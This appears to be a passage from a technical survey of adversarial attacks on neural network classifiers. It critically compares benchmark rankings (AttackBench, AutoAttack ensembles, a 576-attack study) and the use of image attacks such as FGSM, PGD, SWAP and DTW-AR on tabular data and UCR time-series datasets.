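The Carlini-Wagner attack did badly under this query limit. AdvLib's L2 version averages about 82 across the scores Cinà and colleagues list for the five CIFAR-10 networks, eleven points below DDN. The L∞ version scored 62.5, slightly less than the 62.9 of FGSM, which used only 60 queries per image. These results show that the attack is slow, but not that it is weak with enough queries. Carlini and Wagner allowed it about 400,000 queries per image when they compared losses, and its long runs in the DDN comparison found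 the smallest perturbations on MNIST.

Averaging over networks can also understate how well an attack does on most of them. AdvLib's FAB scored between 96.6 and 98.4 under L∞ on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, but 0.6 on the k-winners-take-all network, which pulled its average down to about 78. ALMA had the highest L2 score, 98.4, on the more recent adversarially trained network, but scored only 37.6 on k-winners-take-all. The average is useful to someone who knows nothing about the network under test, but for an ordinary adversarially trained network, the scores on similar networks are a better guide.

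### What the leading attacks share

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, using its direction but not its size. DDN rescales the gradient to length 1, σ-zero rescales it so that its largest entry is 1, and BIM uses only the sign of each entry. Gradient size can change by several orders of magnitude between the original image and the decision boundary, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues noted for cross-entropy. With a normalised gradient, one step size works in both places. Normalising does not help when the gradient has rounded to exactly zero, as it did with level-set training, because there is no direction to follow.

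The top-ranked attacks also shrink their steps as they run. DDN, FMN and σ-zero reduce the step size along a cosine curve until it is very small, while Auto-PGD halves it when progress slows. Few of the top-ranked attacks use momentum or optimisers such as Adam.

This list describes the winning attacks but does not prove why they won, because Cinà and colleagues did not remove each feature from each attack to measure its effect. BIM, in its original form, takes fixed-size steps, yet it came third on CIFAR-10 under L∞, so shrinking steps are not essential for a high score in that norm.

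### One attack, several scores

The same attack can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on its code.

| Attack and test | Higher score | Lower score | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 (original code) | 25.6 (ART) | One random start or five |
| Auto-PGD, L2, ImageNet | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| Auto-PGD, L∞, ImageNet | 97.0 (AdvLib) | 39.1 (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
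| FMN, L2, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 (AdvLib) | About 54 (Foolbox) | None given |

ART's version of Auto-PGD scores only 25.6 in L1 because of a default setting, not a programming error. It starts from five random points at each budget, where the original starts from one. Under AttackBench's rules, the extra starts use up the queries, and the line search stops before it has tried small budgets. ART's version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images, but with perturbations much larger than necessary. In a test at one fixed budget with no query limit, five starts could do better than one, so the low score does not show that Auto-PGD itself is weak.

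*Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes the score of 90.9 to AdvLib, while the conference paper attributes it to the original code. The scores for individual networks support the conference paper, since they average about 91 for the original code and 81 for AdvLib's ordinary Auto-PGD.

The ImageNet gap is harder to explain, because the loss, which Cinà and colleagues point to, does not account for it by itself. The original code used cross-entropy on both datasets, but scored 97.5 on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 39.1 on ImageNet. The loss did make a large difference in Croce and Hein's tests too.

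Implementations also vary in quality within a single library, so an evaluator can't rely on every attack in a good one. Foolbox's version of FMN does as well as the others in L1 and L∞, and its version of DDN is among the best, but its L2 version of FMN performs far worse than the others. Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner waste queries by computing the gradients of two logits separately and subtracting them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

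Other failures are bugs. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if any image in a batch lacks a misclassified starting point. TorchAttacks' DeepFool and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can stop with an indexing error.

The Brendel-Bethge attack did poorly largely because of problems with its starting points. It was among the five worst on CIFAR-10 in L1, L2 and L∞, although it had been the most valuable member of Marro and Lombardi's pool on MNIST. Foolbox's L∞ version scored 90.7 on the network where it succeeded on 92% of images, and 3.9 on the undefended network, where it succeeded on 7.7%. In the σ-zero experiments on one CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 14.7% of images with its default start and on all of them when it began from an image the network already misclassified.

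Some of the low scores are doubtful. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it cannot have followed a gradient. Its 5.2% success rate matches the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Its score should be 0 by the published formula, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66 under both L2 and L∞. This inconsistency makes the order at the bottom of the ranking unreliable, but it hardly affects the leading attacks because they succeeded on nearly every image.

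### How far the ranking applies

No attack reached a perfect score, so the pool always contained some smaller perturbations than the best single attack found. The pool also falls short of the true optimum. On Marro and Lombardi's small networks, pooled distances were 2% to 4% above the exact minimum, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for networks as large as AttackBench's.

The score also depends on the size of the pool. The L0 pool contains six implementations of only five attacks, so σ-zero's score of 98.4 means that it nearly always beat four other attacks. These did not include the Brendel-Bethge attack, its closest competitor in the σ-zero experiments. Since σ-zero beat that attack too, it would probably still rank first in a larger pool, but its score might fall.

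Several of the people who built AttackBench had also helped develop attacks that it ranks, including DDN, FMN, σ-zero and ALMA, and Rony had co-written the AdvLib library. The shared query limit and public code reduce the risk of bias, and ALMA is not in the top five on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the benchmark does not favour all of their attacks. But they knew their own methods best, and a benchmark that relies on default settings favours attacks whose defaults suit its rules. For example, AttackBench's query limit allows about 1,000 steps, the same number used in the σ-zero experiments.

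The ranking also applies only to a limit of 2,000 queries. AutoAttack uses at least 8,800 queries on an image where it fails, and an attack that improves slowly could overtake the leaders with that many.

All nine networks classify photographs, and all the scores use Lp norms. Cinà and colleagues consider the method general enough for other domains, such as malware detection, but they did not test any. The score needs only a distance for each input, but for heartbeat or motion recordings, someone would first have to choose a suitable measure of perturbation size.

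## Combined attacks, and whether one ranking holds across kinds of data

No single attack in AttackBench matched the pool, so an evaluator who can run several attacks gets better results by combining them. Scionis and colleagues used a simple rule to decide how many queries each attack gets and compared the resulting ensembles with AutoAttack, but only on networks that classify photographs. The same attacks may not be the strongest on other kinds of data. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) ranked 576 attacks on images, network traffic, phishing websites and malware, and found that the order often changed.

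### Dividing the queries

Scionis and colleagues used seven minimum-norm attacks, including σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDPGD. They also ran most of them from five random starts, and all of them against each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run was limited to 1,000 queries, and they recorded its smallest successful perturbation every ten queries. They could then see what each run would have found if it had stopped earlier, and test any division of the queries among the runs without repeating the attacks.

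Their rule builds an ensemble step by step:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Work out how much each change would raise the average optimality score, and divide by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query, and repeat until the total runs out or nothing helps.

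Suppose 400 queries for attack A would add 8 points and 1,000 queries for attack B would add 10. The rule picks A, which gains 0.02 points per query against B's 0.01. If B mostly finds the same perturbations as A, B's gain shrinks once A has been chosen, and the next queries may go to a weaker attack that does well on other images. The rule never reassigns queries, so it can miss the best way to divide them among the attacks. But this also means that the 12,000-query ensemble contains the 8,000-query one, which contains the 4,000-query one, so an evaluator can extend a test without starting again.

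Auto-PGD uses a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues wrote a minimum-norm version for the pool. It adjusts the budget within one run, much as FMN does, instead of starting a new run for each budget. The step size changes in proportion to the budget. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the closest adversarial example found so far.

The smallest L∞ ensemble uses 3,200 of its 4,000 queries on the new version and the other 800 on FMN. In L0, σ-zero gets 3,200. The L2 ensembles leave out DDN, which ranked first for that norm in AttackBench, and use ALMA, Auto-PGD and a variant of PDPGD. An ensemble needs attacks that succeed where its other members do badly, so the best single attack may add little. The set of networks also differs from AttackBench's. All the networks used with the ensembles had some defence, and ALMA had the highest L2 score on one of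 AttackBench's adversarially trained networks.

### How much the ensembles gain over AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose the divisions using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the divisions also work on networks that were not used to choose them.

A run of AutoAttack shows only whether it succeeded at one budget, which is not enough to calculate an optimality score. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Nine of the budgets were percentiles of the distances found by their own pool of attacks, and the tenth was the standard budget for the norm.

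The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensemble on the 13 test networks. A positive margin favours the ensemble.

| Norm | Ensemble's score at least as high | Median margin in score (range) | At least as strong at the standard budget | Mean margin in robust accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 (one tie) | 1.2 (0 to 2.1) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 2.5 (−0.04 to 4.8) | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
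| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.0) | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The L∞ margins in score are so small that drawing straight lines between the measured points could account for some of them. Where the true curve flattens out, the line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the curve steepens, the effect is reversed. At the standard budget, which needs no interpolation, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. It beat the ensemble on eight networks, tied on four and lost on one, with an average difference of two images in a thousand. Scionis and colleagues note that this comparison favours AutoAttack, because they had optimised their ensembles for the whole curve.

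The ensemble is a stronger L2 attack than AutoAttack on some networks. On one ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 3, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the ensemble reduced it to 15.5%, both measured directly. But of the 13 test networks, 12 were trained to resist L∞ perturbations and one to resist L0. On the four L2-trained networks in the other group, the two attacks agreed to within 0.1 percentage points at the standard budget. AutoAttack therefore gives a good estimate of L2 robustness for a network trained against L2.

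Extra queries helped least in L∞, where tripling them from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score by 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 in L2 and 1.1 in L1. AutoAttack's query count varies because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. At the standard budgets, it averaged from about 190 to 7,000 queries per image across the test networks.

Every attack in the ensembles' pool follows gradients, so all of them could fail against a network with masked gradients. An attack's optimality score would not reveal this failure, because the rest of the pool would fail too. AutoAttack partly avoids this weakness by including Square, which needs no gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool.

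### Rankings that depend on the budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets to measure how far the ranking depends on the budget. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 defences for L2 on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places, and all ten defences for L∞ on ImageNet moved by at least two places.

One case compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together and the other against L∞ attacks alone. Under the 12,000-query ensemble with an L2 budget of 0.5, the first network kept 58.9% accuracy and the second kept 70.3%. At larger budgets, the network trained against all three norms is more accurate.

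Counting places in the ranking exaggerates some of these changes. Two CIFAR-10 networks had the same accuracy, 67.8%, under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, so a different result on a single image could put either one ahead.

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under a network's curve by the area for a hypothetical network that resists attacks on each image as well as the group's best defence for that image. The two networks in the L2 example score almost the same on this measure, at 60.4% and 59.5%. The measure is also biased, because it gives a range of very large budgets as much weight as an equally wide range of small ones, even if a person would notice the larger changes.

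The choice of norm matters at least as much. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first of 20 under L∞ ranked between 13th and 16th under the other norms. Another network, trained against L0 attacks, ranked first under L0 and 18th under the other norms.

### 576 attacks from six parts

Sheatsley and colleagues treated attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts. Some parts turn the model's gradients into a direction, and others move the input.

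| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, DLR, or just the correct class's logit |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
| Norm that shapes each step | L0, L2 or L∞ |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, Adam, Auto-PGD's or FAB's |
| Random start | Yes or no |
| Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution | Yes or no |

Some attacks choose which inputs to change with a saliency map, which combines the gradients of all the classes' logits. JSMA, an older L0 attack, uses one to choose a single input value at each step. PGD does not use a saliency map. It combines cross-entropy loss, L∞ steps, plain gradient descent and a random start. BIM is the same attack without the random start.

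Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues count eight as known and 568 as new, but some of the new ones resemble published attacks. They list Auto-PGD only under L∞, although its inventors had also published an L2 version. The two attacks that needed the smallest L2 perturbations on MNIST combine Auto-PGD's optimiser with the DLR loss and L2 steps, one with a random start and one without.

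To rank 576 attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues plotted model accuracy against budget for each one. They then took the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, and call this lower boundary the Pareto Ensemble Attack. An attack ranks higher if the area between its curve and the boundary is smaller. No single attack matched the boundary at every budget.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack's boundary is a slightly less demanding standard than AttackBench's pool, which uses the smallest distance for each image. If one attack fools a model only on the first of two images and another only on the second, there are two errors under the pool but one under the Pareto Ensemble Attack.

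The budget can also include computing time. Sheatsley and colleagues define it as the perturbation's norm plus θ times the time taken, and vary θ from 0 to 2. This penalises slow attacks but, unlike a count of queries, it makes the result depend on the hardware and the code.

They ran untargeted attacks on seven datasets, four of which contain no images:

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Input values | Images? |
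|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Websites, as phishing or legitimate | 48 | No |
| NSL-KDD | Network traffic, to detect intrusions | 41 | No |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network traffic, to detect intrusions | 48 | No |
| MalMem | Programs, from dumps of computer memory | 58 | No |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 | Yes |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 784 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects in colour photographs | 3,072 | Yes |

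### Which parts helped

Sheatsley and colleagues compared the options for each part under particular conditions, such as one dataset or one norm. Of 1,690 comparisons on models without adversarial training, 1,536 gave a statistically clear result.

The tanh substitution lost all 86 of its clear comparisons. L∞ steps won 163 of 205 against the other norms, and using no saliency map won 131 of 187. A random start won 51 of 83, but it works poorly with L0 because changing many input values at once uses up most of the budget. Adam won about half of the comparisons between optimisers, plain descent a third and Auto-PGD's optimiser 16%. Among the losses, the correct class's logit won 224 of 472 comparisons, cross-entropy 161, Carlini-Wagner 87 and DLR none.

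DLR probably performs poorly for a technical reason. The loss uses the third-highest logit, which a two-class model lacks, so Sheatsley and colleagues substituted the second-highest. With logits of 5 for the correct class and 3 for the other, the loss is then −(5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = −1. With logits of 5 and 4 it is still −1. The loss stays constant until the predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. A quarter of the 576 attacks use DLR, so on two-class data such as Phishing, this flaw could change the ranking for a reason unrelated to the data itself.

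The Carlini-Wagner attack was also at a disadvantage because Sheatsley and colleagues fixed its constant c at 1 to save computation, instead of searching for the best value. On MNIST, this version needed twice the L2 perturbation of the best attack to bring accuracy below 1%, but that is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

A component that does well on average isn't always part of the best attack. The best L0 and L2 attacks on MNIST both used the DLR loss, and the best L2 and L∞ attacks used Auto-PGD's optimiser instead of Adam. The averages include many combinations that no one would choose to run. AttackBench tested complete attacks, and few of its top-ranked ones used Adam.

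### Where the order changed

Sheatsley and colleagues measured agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. They published the values as shaded charts without numbers, so for most of their findings readers can only roughly estimate how large a change was.

For L∞, the ranking on MNIST was almost the same as on Fashion-MNIST, and the ranking on NSL-KDD was almost the same as on UNSW-NB15. The rankings on image data agreed less with those on network traffic. The L2 rankings agreed moderately across most datasets, and the L0 rankings agreed well. In every norm, the ranking on CIFAR-10 was unlike that on any other dataset, including the two other image datasets.

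Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, about four times as many as MNIST has, but the models also differed. The four non-image datasets had small fully connected networks, with as few as 15 hidden units. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had nearly identical small convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 had a much deeper one. Because the researchers never tested one kind of network on every dataset, they cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model.

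Adversarial training caused the largest change in ranking for which a figure is reported. With distortion measured in L2 and computing time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. That is worse than the median of about 288 expected from a random ordering.

Most comparisons between parts changed much less, and only 334 of the 1,690 shifted by ten percentage points or more. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of comparisons on the robust model, 45 percentage points more than on the ordinary one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well because the model's adversarial training used the same loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, by contrast, DLR was the stronger loss on average.

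Giving weight to computing time hardly changed the L∞ rankings. The L2 rankings changed gradually as that weight increased, while the L0 rankings changed as soon as computing time had any weight.

### Tables of features

Later studies of tabular data, in which each input is a row of separate features, also found that attacks ranked differently than on images. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image attacks on 11 such datasets. FGSM, BIM and PGD succeeded more often than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on census records (Adult) and criminal-justice records (COMPAS). Nearly all the attacks did well on an electricity dataset.

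He and colleagues suggest that L∞ attacks suit tables with both numbers and categories. But the comparison may mostly reflect how few steps they used for the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran it for 10 steps for each value of c, or 100 in total, while its inventors had used 10,000 for each value.

Attacks on tables also produce many rows that could not exist, which is rarely a problem with images. In the census data, 99 of the 105 input columns are zeros and ones that encode categories such as marital status, and changing several of them slightly gives a row that describes no possible person. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, count an attack as successful only if the altered row obeys the rules of its dataset. Some features must stay fixed, some must be whole numbers, and some must be consistent with others, as when a total must equal the sum of its parts.

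Their gradient attack, CAPGD, adds these rules to Auto-PGD. It penalises violations in the loss, and after each step it recalculates any feature that the others determine. On five models of phishing web addresses, with an L2 budget of 0.5, it lowered accuracy from 92–95% to 11–73%. On five models of botnet traffic, whose data must satisfy 360 rules, it did not change accuracy.

At least one botnet model was vulnerable to a stronger attack. Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with a genetic search that needs no gradients, and in one case the combination lowered accuracy by 96.1 points more than CAPGD alone. That case must have been a botnet model, because no other model had that much accuracy left after CAPGD. The rules for valid rows had stopped the gradient attack, but the combined attack found rows that obeyed the rules and still fooled the model.

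### What carries over to signals

Network and malware features differ from both images and sampled signals. A row of 48 features mixes units and has no natural order. A heart or motion recording has hundreds or thousands of readings, usually in a few units and in time order, and neighbouring readings tend to be similar. In these respects a recording is more like an image than a table, and convolutional networks can process both recordings and images. This resemblance is not enough to predict which attack will be strongest, because even among image collections, the two with 784 pixels per image gave a different ranking from CIFAR-10.

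These studies therefore justify running several attacks on each new kind of signal and repeating the comparison after adversarial training. They do not show in advance which attack will be strongest on signals.

Signals can also be subject to physical constraints. Two sensors on one device may have to give consistent readings of the same movement, and a physical quantity may be unable to jump between consecutive readings. PGD's clipping limits each reading separately and enforces neither constraint, so a high success rate could partly reflect recordings that no working sensor would produce.

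## Image attacks applied to the UCR archive of time series

The UCR archive is a public collection of time-series datasets from the University of California, Riverside. It includes data on heartbeats, engine noise and electricity demand, as well as spectra of food, where the horizontal axis is wavelength instead of time. The 2015 version has 85 datasets and the 2018 version has 128. Researchers who attack time-series classifiers usually test on this archive, and most began with attacks designed for images.

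### What a budget of 0.1 means

A simple time series is a list of numbers, one per time step. FGSM and PGD work on this list as they do on pixels, but sensor readings have no natural range like the 0 to 1 used for pixel values. Researchers therefore usually normalise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and most UCR series come in this form. An L∞ budget of 0.1, the usual choice, lets an attacker change every reading by up to a tenth of that series' standard deviation. If the original recording had a standard deviation of 5 millivolts, the limit is 0.5 millivolts.

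A normalised series of T steps has an L2 norm of √T, and a perturbation that uses the full budget of 0.1 at every step has an L2 norm of 0.1√T. The perturbation therefore has 10% of the signal's amplitude and 1% of its power, however long the series is.

The budget's size relative to the signal's range depends on the signal's shape. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a budget of 0.1, but there it is multiplied by the difference between each series' highest and lowest values. The table compares the two rules.

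| Shape of the series | Range after normalisation | Budget of 0.1 as a share of the range | Budget under the range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave | 2 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Sine wave | 2.83 | 3.5% | 0.28 |
| Flat line with one spike in 100 steps | 10.05 | 1% | 1.0 |

For the series with a spike, the second rule allows changes ten times as large, although a paper could describe either budget as 0.1.

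### The first test on 85 datasets

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues trained a ResNet on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive and attacked it with FGSM and BIM, using a budget of 0.1. This ResNet is a convolutional network that averages its features over time before choosing a class. FGSM lowered accuracy by an average of 43.2 and BIM by 56.89.

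The paper gives both figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. On the Beef dataset, the two attacks lowered accuracy by 56.7% and 66.7%, which correspond to 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. If these were shares of the accuracy before the attack, both figures would be possible only if the network had originally classified all 30 series correctly.

These drops in accuracy can understate how often the attacks succeeded. The attacks did not use the true labels, so they pushed each series away from the class that the network predicted. If that prediction was already wrong, a successful attack could correct it. On the Ham dataset, which has two classes, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%. An attack that reversed every prediction would have left 20%, so most of the remaining 21% may be mistakes that the attack corrected.

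BIM's advantage over FGSM was clearest on FordA, a dataset of engine noise. At larger budgets BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM became unreliable, as it had on ImageNet. The perturbed series also lowered the accuracy of another convolutional network that the attacks had not used, by 38.2 points with FGSM and 42.8 with BIM.

### Are short series harder to fool?

Accuracy fell on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, where the network was only 30% accurate before the attacks. Three of the six most resistant datasets were synthetic (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control). The second most resistant was ItalyPowerDemand, where the task is to distinguish winter from summer electricity demand. Its series are the shortest in the archive, with 24 values each, and on one example both attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 to succeed.

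Ismail Fawaz and colleagues expected short series to be harder to fool because the attacker has fewer values to change. The linear example from the opening section supports this if the weights stay the same size. With a weight of 0.01 on every step, a budget of 0.1 can shift the score by 0.024 on a 24-step series and by 0.72 on a 720-step series.

Their ResNet averages over time, however, so the weight of each step shrinks as the series gets longer. A simple average gives each step a weight of 1/24 in the short series and 1/720 in the long one, and an attack can shift the average by at most 0.1 in both. Roughly the same holds for a network that slides a filter along the series and averages the results, so extra steps alone do not give the attacker more influence over its score.

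Length could still matter because averaging over a long series dilutes the evidence for the correct class, which would make the classifier easier to fool. Suppose that only 20 steps distinguish one class from another. They make up most of a 24-step series but only 4% of a 500-step one, where the attacker can also use the other 96%. This would not apply to engine noise if the classes differ throughout the recording.

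The published results do not show whether the length of a series affects its vulnerability. BIM lowered accuracy by 70.2 points on FordA, which has 500 steps per series, and by 57 points on SmallKitchenAppliances, which has 720. The three resistant synthetic datasets are fairly short, at 60 to 128 steps, but they also have simple patterns, so either property could explain their resistance. A better test would resample one dataset to several lengths and train a network on each version.

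### Classifiers without gradients

Some time-series classifiers have no gradient for an attack to follow. A common one, 1-NN DTW, gives a new series the label of the most similar series in its training set. It measures similarity by dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of the time axis to align the two series.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked this classifier through a substitute, a small neural network (the student) trained to imitate its outputs. They then trained a second network, which takes a series and the student's gradient and produces a perturbed series in one pass. They call the attack white-box if the student learns from the classifier's scores and black-box if it learns only from its labels, but both are substitute-model attacks as defined earlier. For comparison, they also attacked a convolutional network using its own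 gradients.

Karim and colleagues found adversarial series for both classifiers, a convolutional network and 1-NN DTW, on all 42 UCR datasets they tried. The direct attack on the convolutional network found significantly more than the attacks on 1-NN DTW, and they conclude that the convolutional network is more vulnerable. But that attack used the network's true gradients, while the attacks on 1-NN DTW used the gradients of a model that imitates it. Comparing the label-only attacks would be fairer, because they treat both classifiers alike, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of their results. Karim and colleagues write in one passage that these attacks found more adversarial series for the convolutional network than for 1-NN DTW, and in another that they found the fewest for the convolutional network.

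The perturbations were also large. Karim and colleagues measure them by mean squared error, which for the label-only attack on the convolutional network was 0.049 on one heart dataset and 0.269 on a water-quality dataset. The square roots, 0.22 and 0.52, give the typical change per time step, which is two to five times the usual budget of 0.1. Success also depended on the target class. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found no adversarial series when the target was class 1. When the target was class 2, those three found 9, 3 and 1, and the direct attack found 37.

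In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (2020), Harford, Karim and Darabi extended the method to series with several channels, such as readings from several sensors. They found adversarial series on all 18 datasets they tested.

### Aiming at the runner-up class

A targeted attack is easier if the target class already has a high score. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, criticise an earlier time-series attack, the Gradient Method, for choosing its target at random. They instead target the class with the second-highest probability and try to leave the other classes' scores unchanged.

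SWAP adds a network's two highest class probabilities and assigns 48% of the sum to the original class and 52% to the runner-up. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.432, 0.468 and 0.1. The attack takes 1,000 gradient steps to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's output and these targets, changing the value at each time step by at most 0.1. Dong and colleagues tested SWAP on InceptionTime, a convolutional network, across the 128 UCR datasets. They report a success rate above 50%, an 18% increase over existing methods.

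Later studies disagree about whether SWAP is stronger than PGD. The table compares results from *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025). It gives the share of attacked series that an undefended network misclassified. Han's figures include series that the network already misclassified without an attack.

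| Study and network | SWAP | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, InceptionTime | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet18 | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Han, InceptionTime | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| Han, ResNet18 (some of the datasets) | 40.8% | 50.5% |

The likely reason is that the two studies mean different things by PGD. Li and colleagues describe theirs as choosing a random target class, whereas ordinary PGD has no target, and one of their charts labels it the Gradient Method. These results therefore support targeting the runner-up class rather than a random one, but they do not show that SWAP is stronger than ordinary PGD.

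Using the logit margin is also a simpler way to target the runner-up class, and the target can change during the attack. SWAP keeps the original runner-up as its target even if the boundary with another class is closer.

### Jagged lines and smooth perturbations

FGSM often moves neighbouring values in opposite directions. These changes look like faint grain in a photograph, but like saw teeth on a plotted line, where each value sets the line's height. A normalised sine wave with a 500-step cycle never changes by more than 0.018 between steps, while an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.1 can change by 0.2 between steps. The same perturbation would be much harder to see on a recording that is already jagged, such as engine noise.

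An L∞ budget cannot prevent this because it limits each value separately. The smoothed version of the Gradient Method adds two penalties to the attack's loss:

α‖r‖ + γ Σ |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ|,

where r is the perturbation and α and γ are fixed weights. The first term penalises large perturbations and the second penalises jumps between neighbouring steps. The perturbations (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same L2 and L∞ sizes, but their jumps add up to 0.6 and 0. According to Dong and colleagues, the size penalty roughly halved the amount of noise compared with BIM, while the smoothness penalty lowered the success rate.

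Li and colleagues instead added to SWAP a penalty on the slowly varying part of the perturbation, so that the attack would favour rapid changes. Across five networks, the success rate rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, but the average L2 size of successful perturbations fell by 30% to 44%. On InceptionTime, the average size fell from 1.060 to 0.740.

Some of that reduction could come from using any penalty on the perturbation. Li and colleagues also ran SWAP with an ordinary L2 penalty, and on InceptionTime the average perturbation size was 0.935 at almost the same success rate. This suggests that rapid changes help, unless a heavier L2 penalty would have worked as well. The averages also mix series of different lengths. An L2 size of 0.74 corresponds to a typical change of 0.15 per step over 24 steps, but 0.028 per step over 720.

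Rapid changes can therefore make a perturbation both smaller in L2 and easier to see. They may also make it easier to remove. In the same study, smoothing the input or adding random noise before classification lowered the attacks' success rates, and noise worked especially well against high-frequency perturbations.

Software can also look for these changes. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors on clean series. One uses the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a whole series contains, and the other uses wavelets, which also locate brief changes in time. They tested the detectors on six multivariate datasets, five of human activity and one of other motion data, and used the higher of the two detection rates. For Auto-PGD with a budget of 0.1, that rate was 100% on five datasets and 90.6% on the sixth. DeepFool was harder to detect,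 with rates of 54.2% on one dataset and 15.6% on another.

The comparison favours DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, while Auto-PGD is not designed to use less than its full budget. With a smaller budget, Auto-PGD might be as hard to detect as DeepFool. On five datasets, the detectors also raised false alarms on 3.7% to 12.2% of clean series. On the sixth, BasicMotions, the Fourier detector flagged every clean series, so the combined system could not separate clean from attacked data. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, as an adaptive attack would be.

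### Distances made for time series

The usual norms compare two series step by step, so a small shift in time can produce a large distance. For example, if a pulse arrives one step early, as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the L2 distance between the two series is 1.41 and the L∞ distance is 1. Dynamic time warping aligns the pulses and gives a distance of 0.

To find that distance, a computer fills in a table with a row for each step of one series and a column for each step of the other:

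C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min[C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)].

Each cell holds the difference between two values, d, plus the smallest total distance needed to reach that cell. The last cell holds the total distance between the two series, and the path to it shows which steps the method matched. The diagonal path matches each step with the same step in the other series, which gives the ordinary step-by-step distance.

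*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) combines this distance with a Carlini-Wagner loss in a targeted attack called DTW-AR. Computing the distance exactly at every gradient step would be slow, since two series of 500 points need a table of 250,000 cells, and the best path changes as the attack proceeds. DTW-AR instead picks a random path at the start and minimises the distance along it. The true warping distance is the minimum over all paths, so it is never larger than the distance along the chosen path. Different random paths lead to different adversarial series, which Belkhouja and colleagues then use for adversarial training.

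They argue that L2 is a poor limit because a small L2 change can turn a series into a true example of another class. They also prove that a limit on warping distance allows every perturbation that the same numerical limit on squared L2 distance allows, and some others. This result weakens their argument, because any perturbations within the L2 limit that really change the class are also within the warping limit. The warping limit would have to be smaller to exclude them.

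The right distance also depends on what the classifier should ignore. A distance that allows warping suits a gesture that people perform at different speeds. It would be a bad choice where timing separates the classes, because an attacker could then change the correct answer while the measured distance stayed at or near zero. Belkhouja and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples depend on the task in this way.

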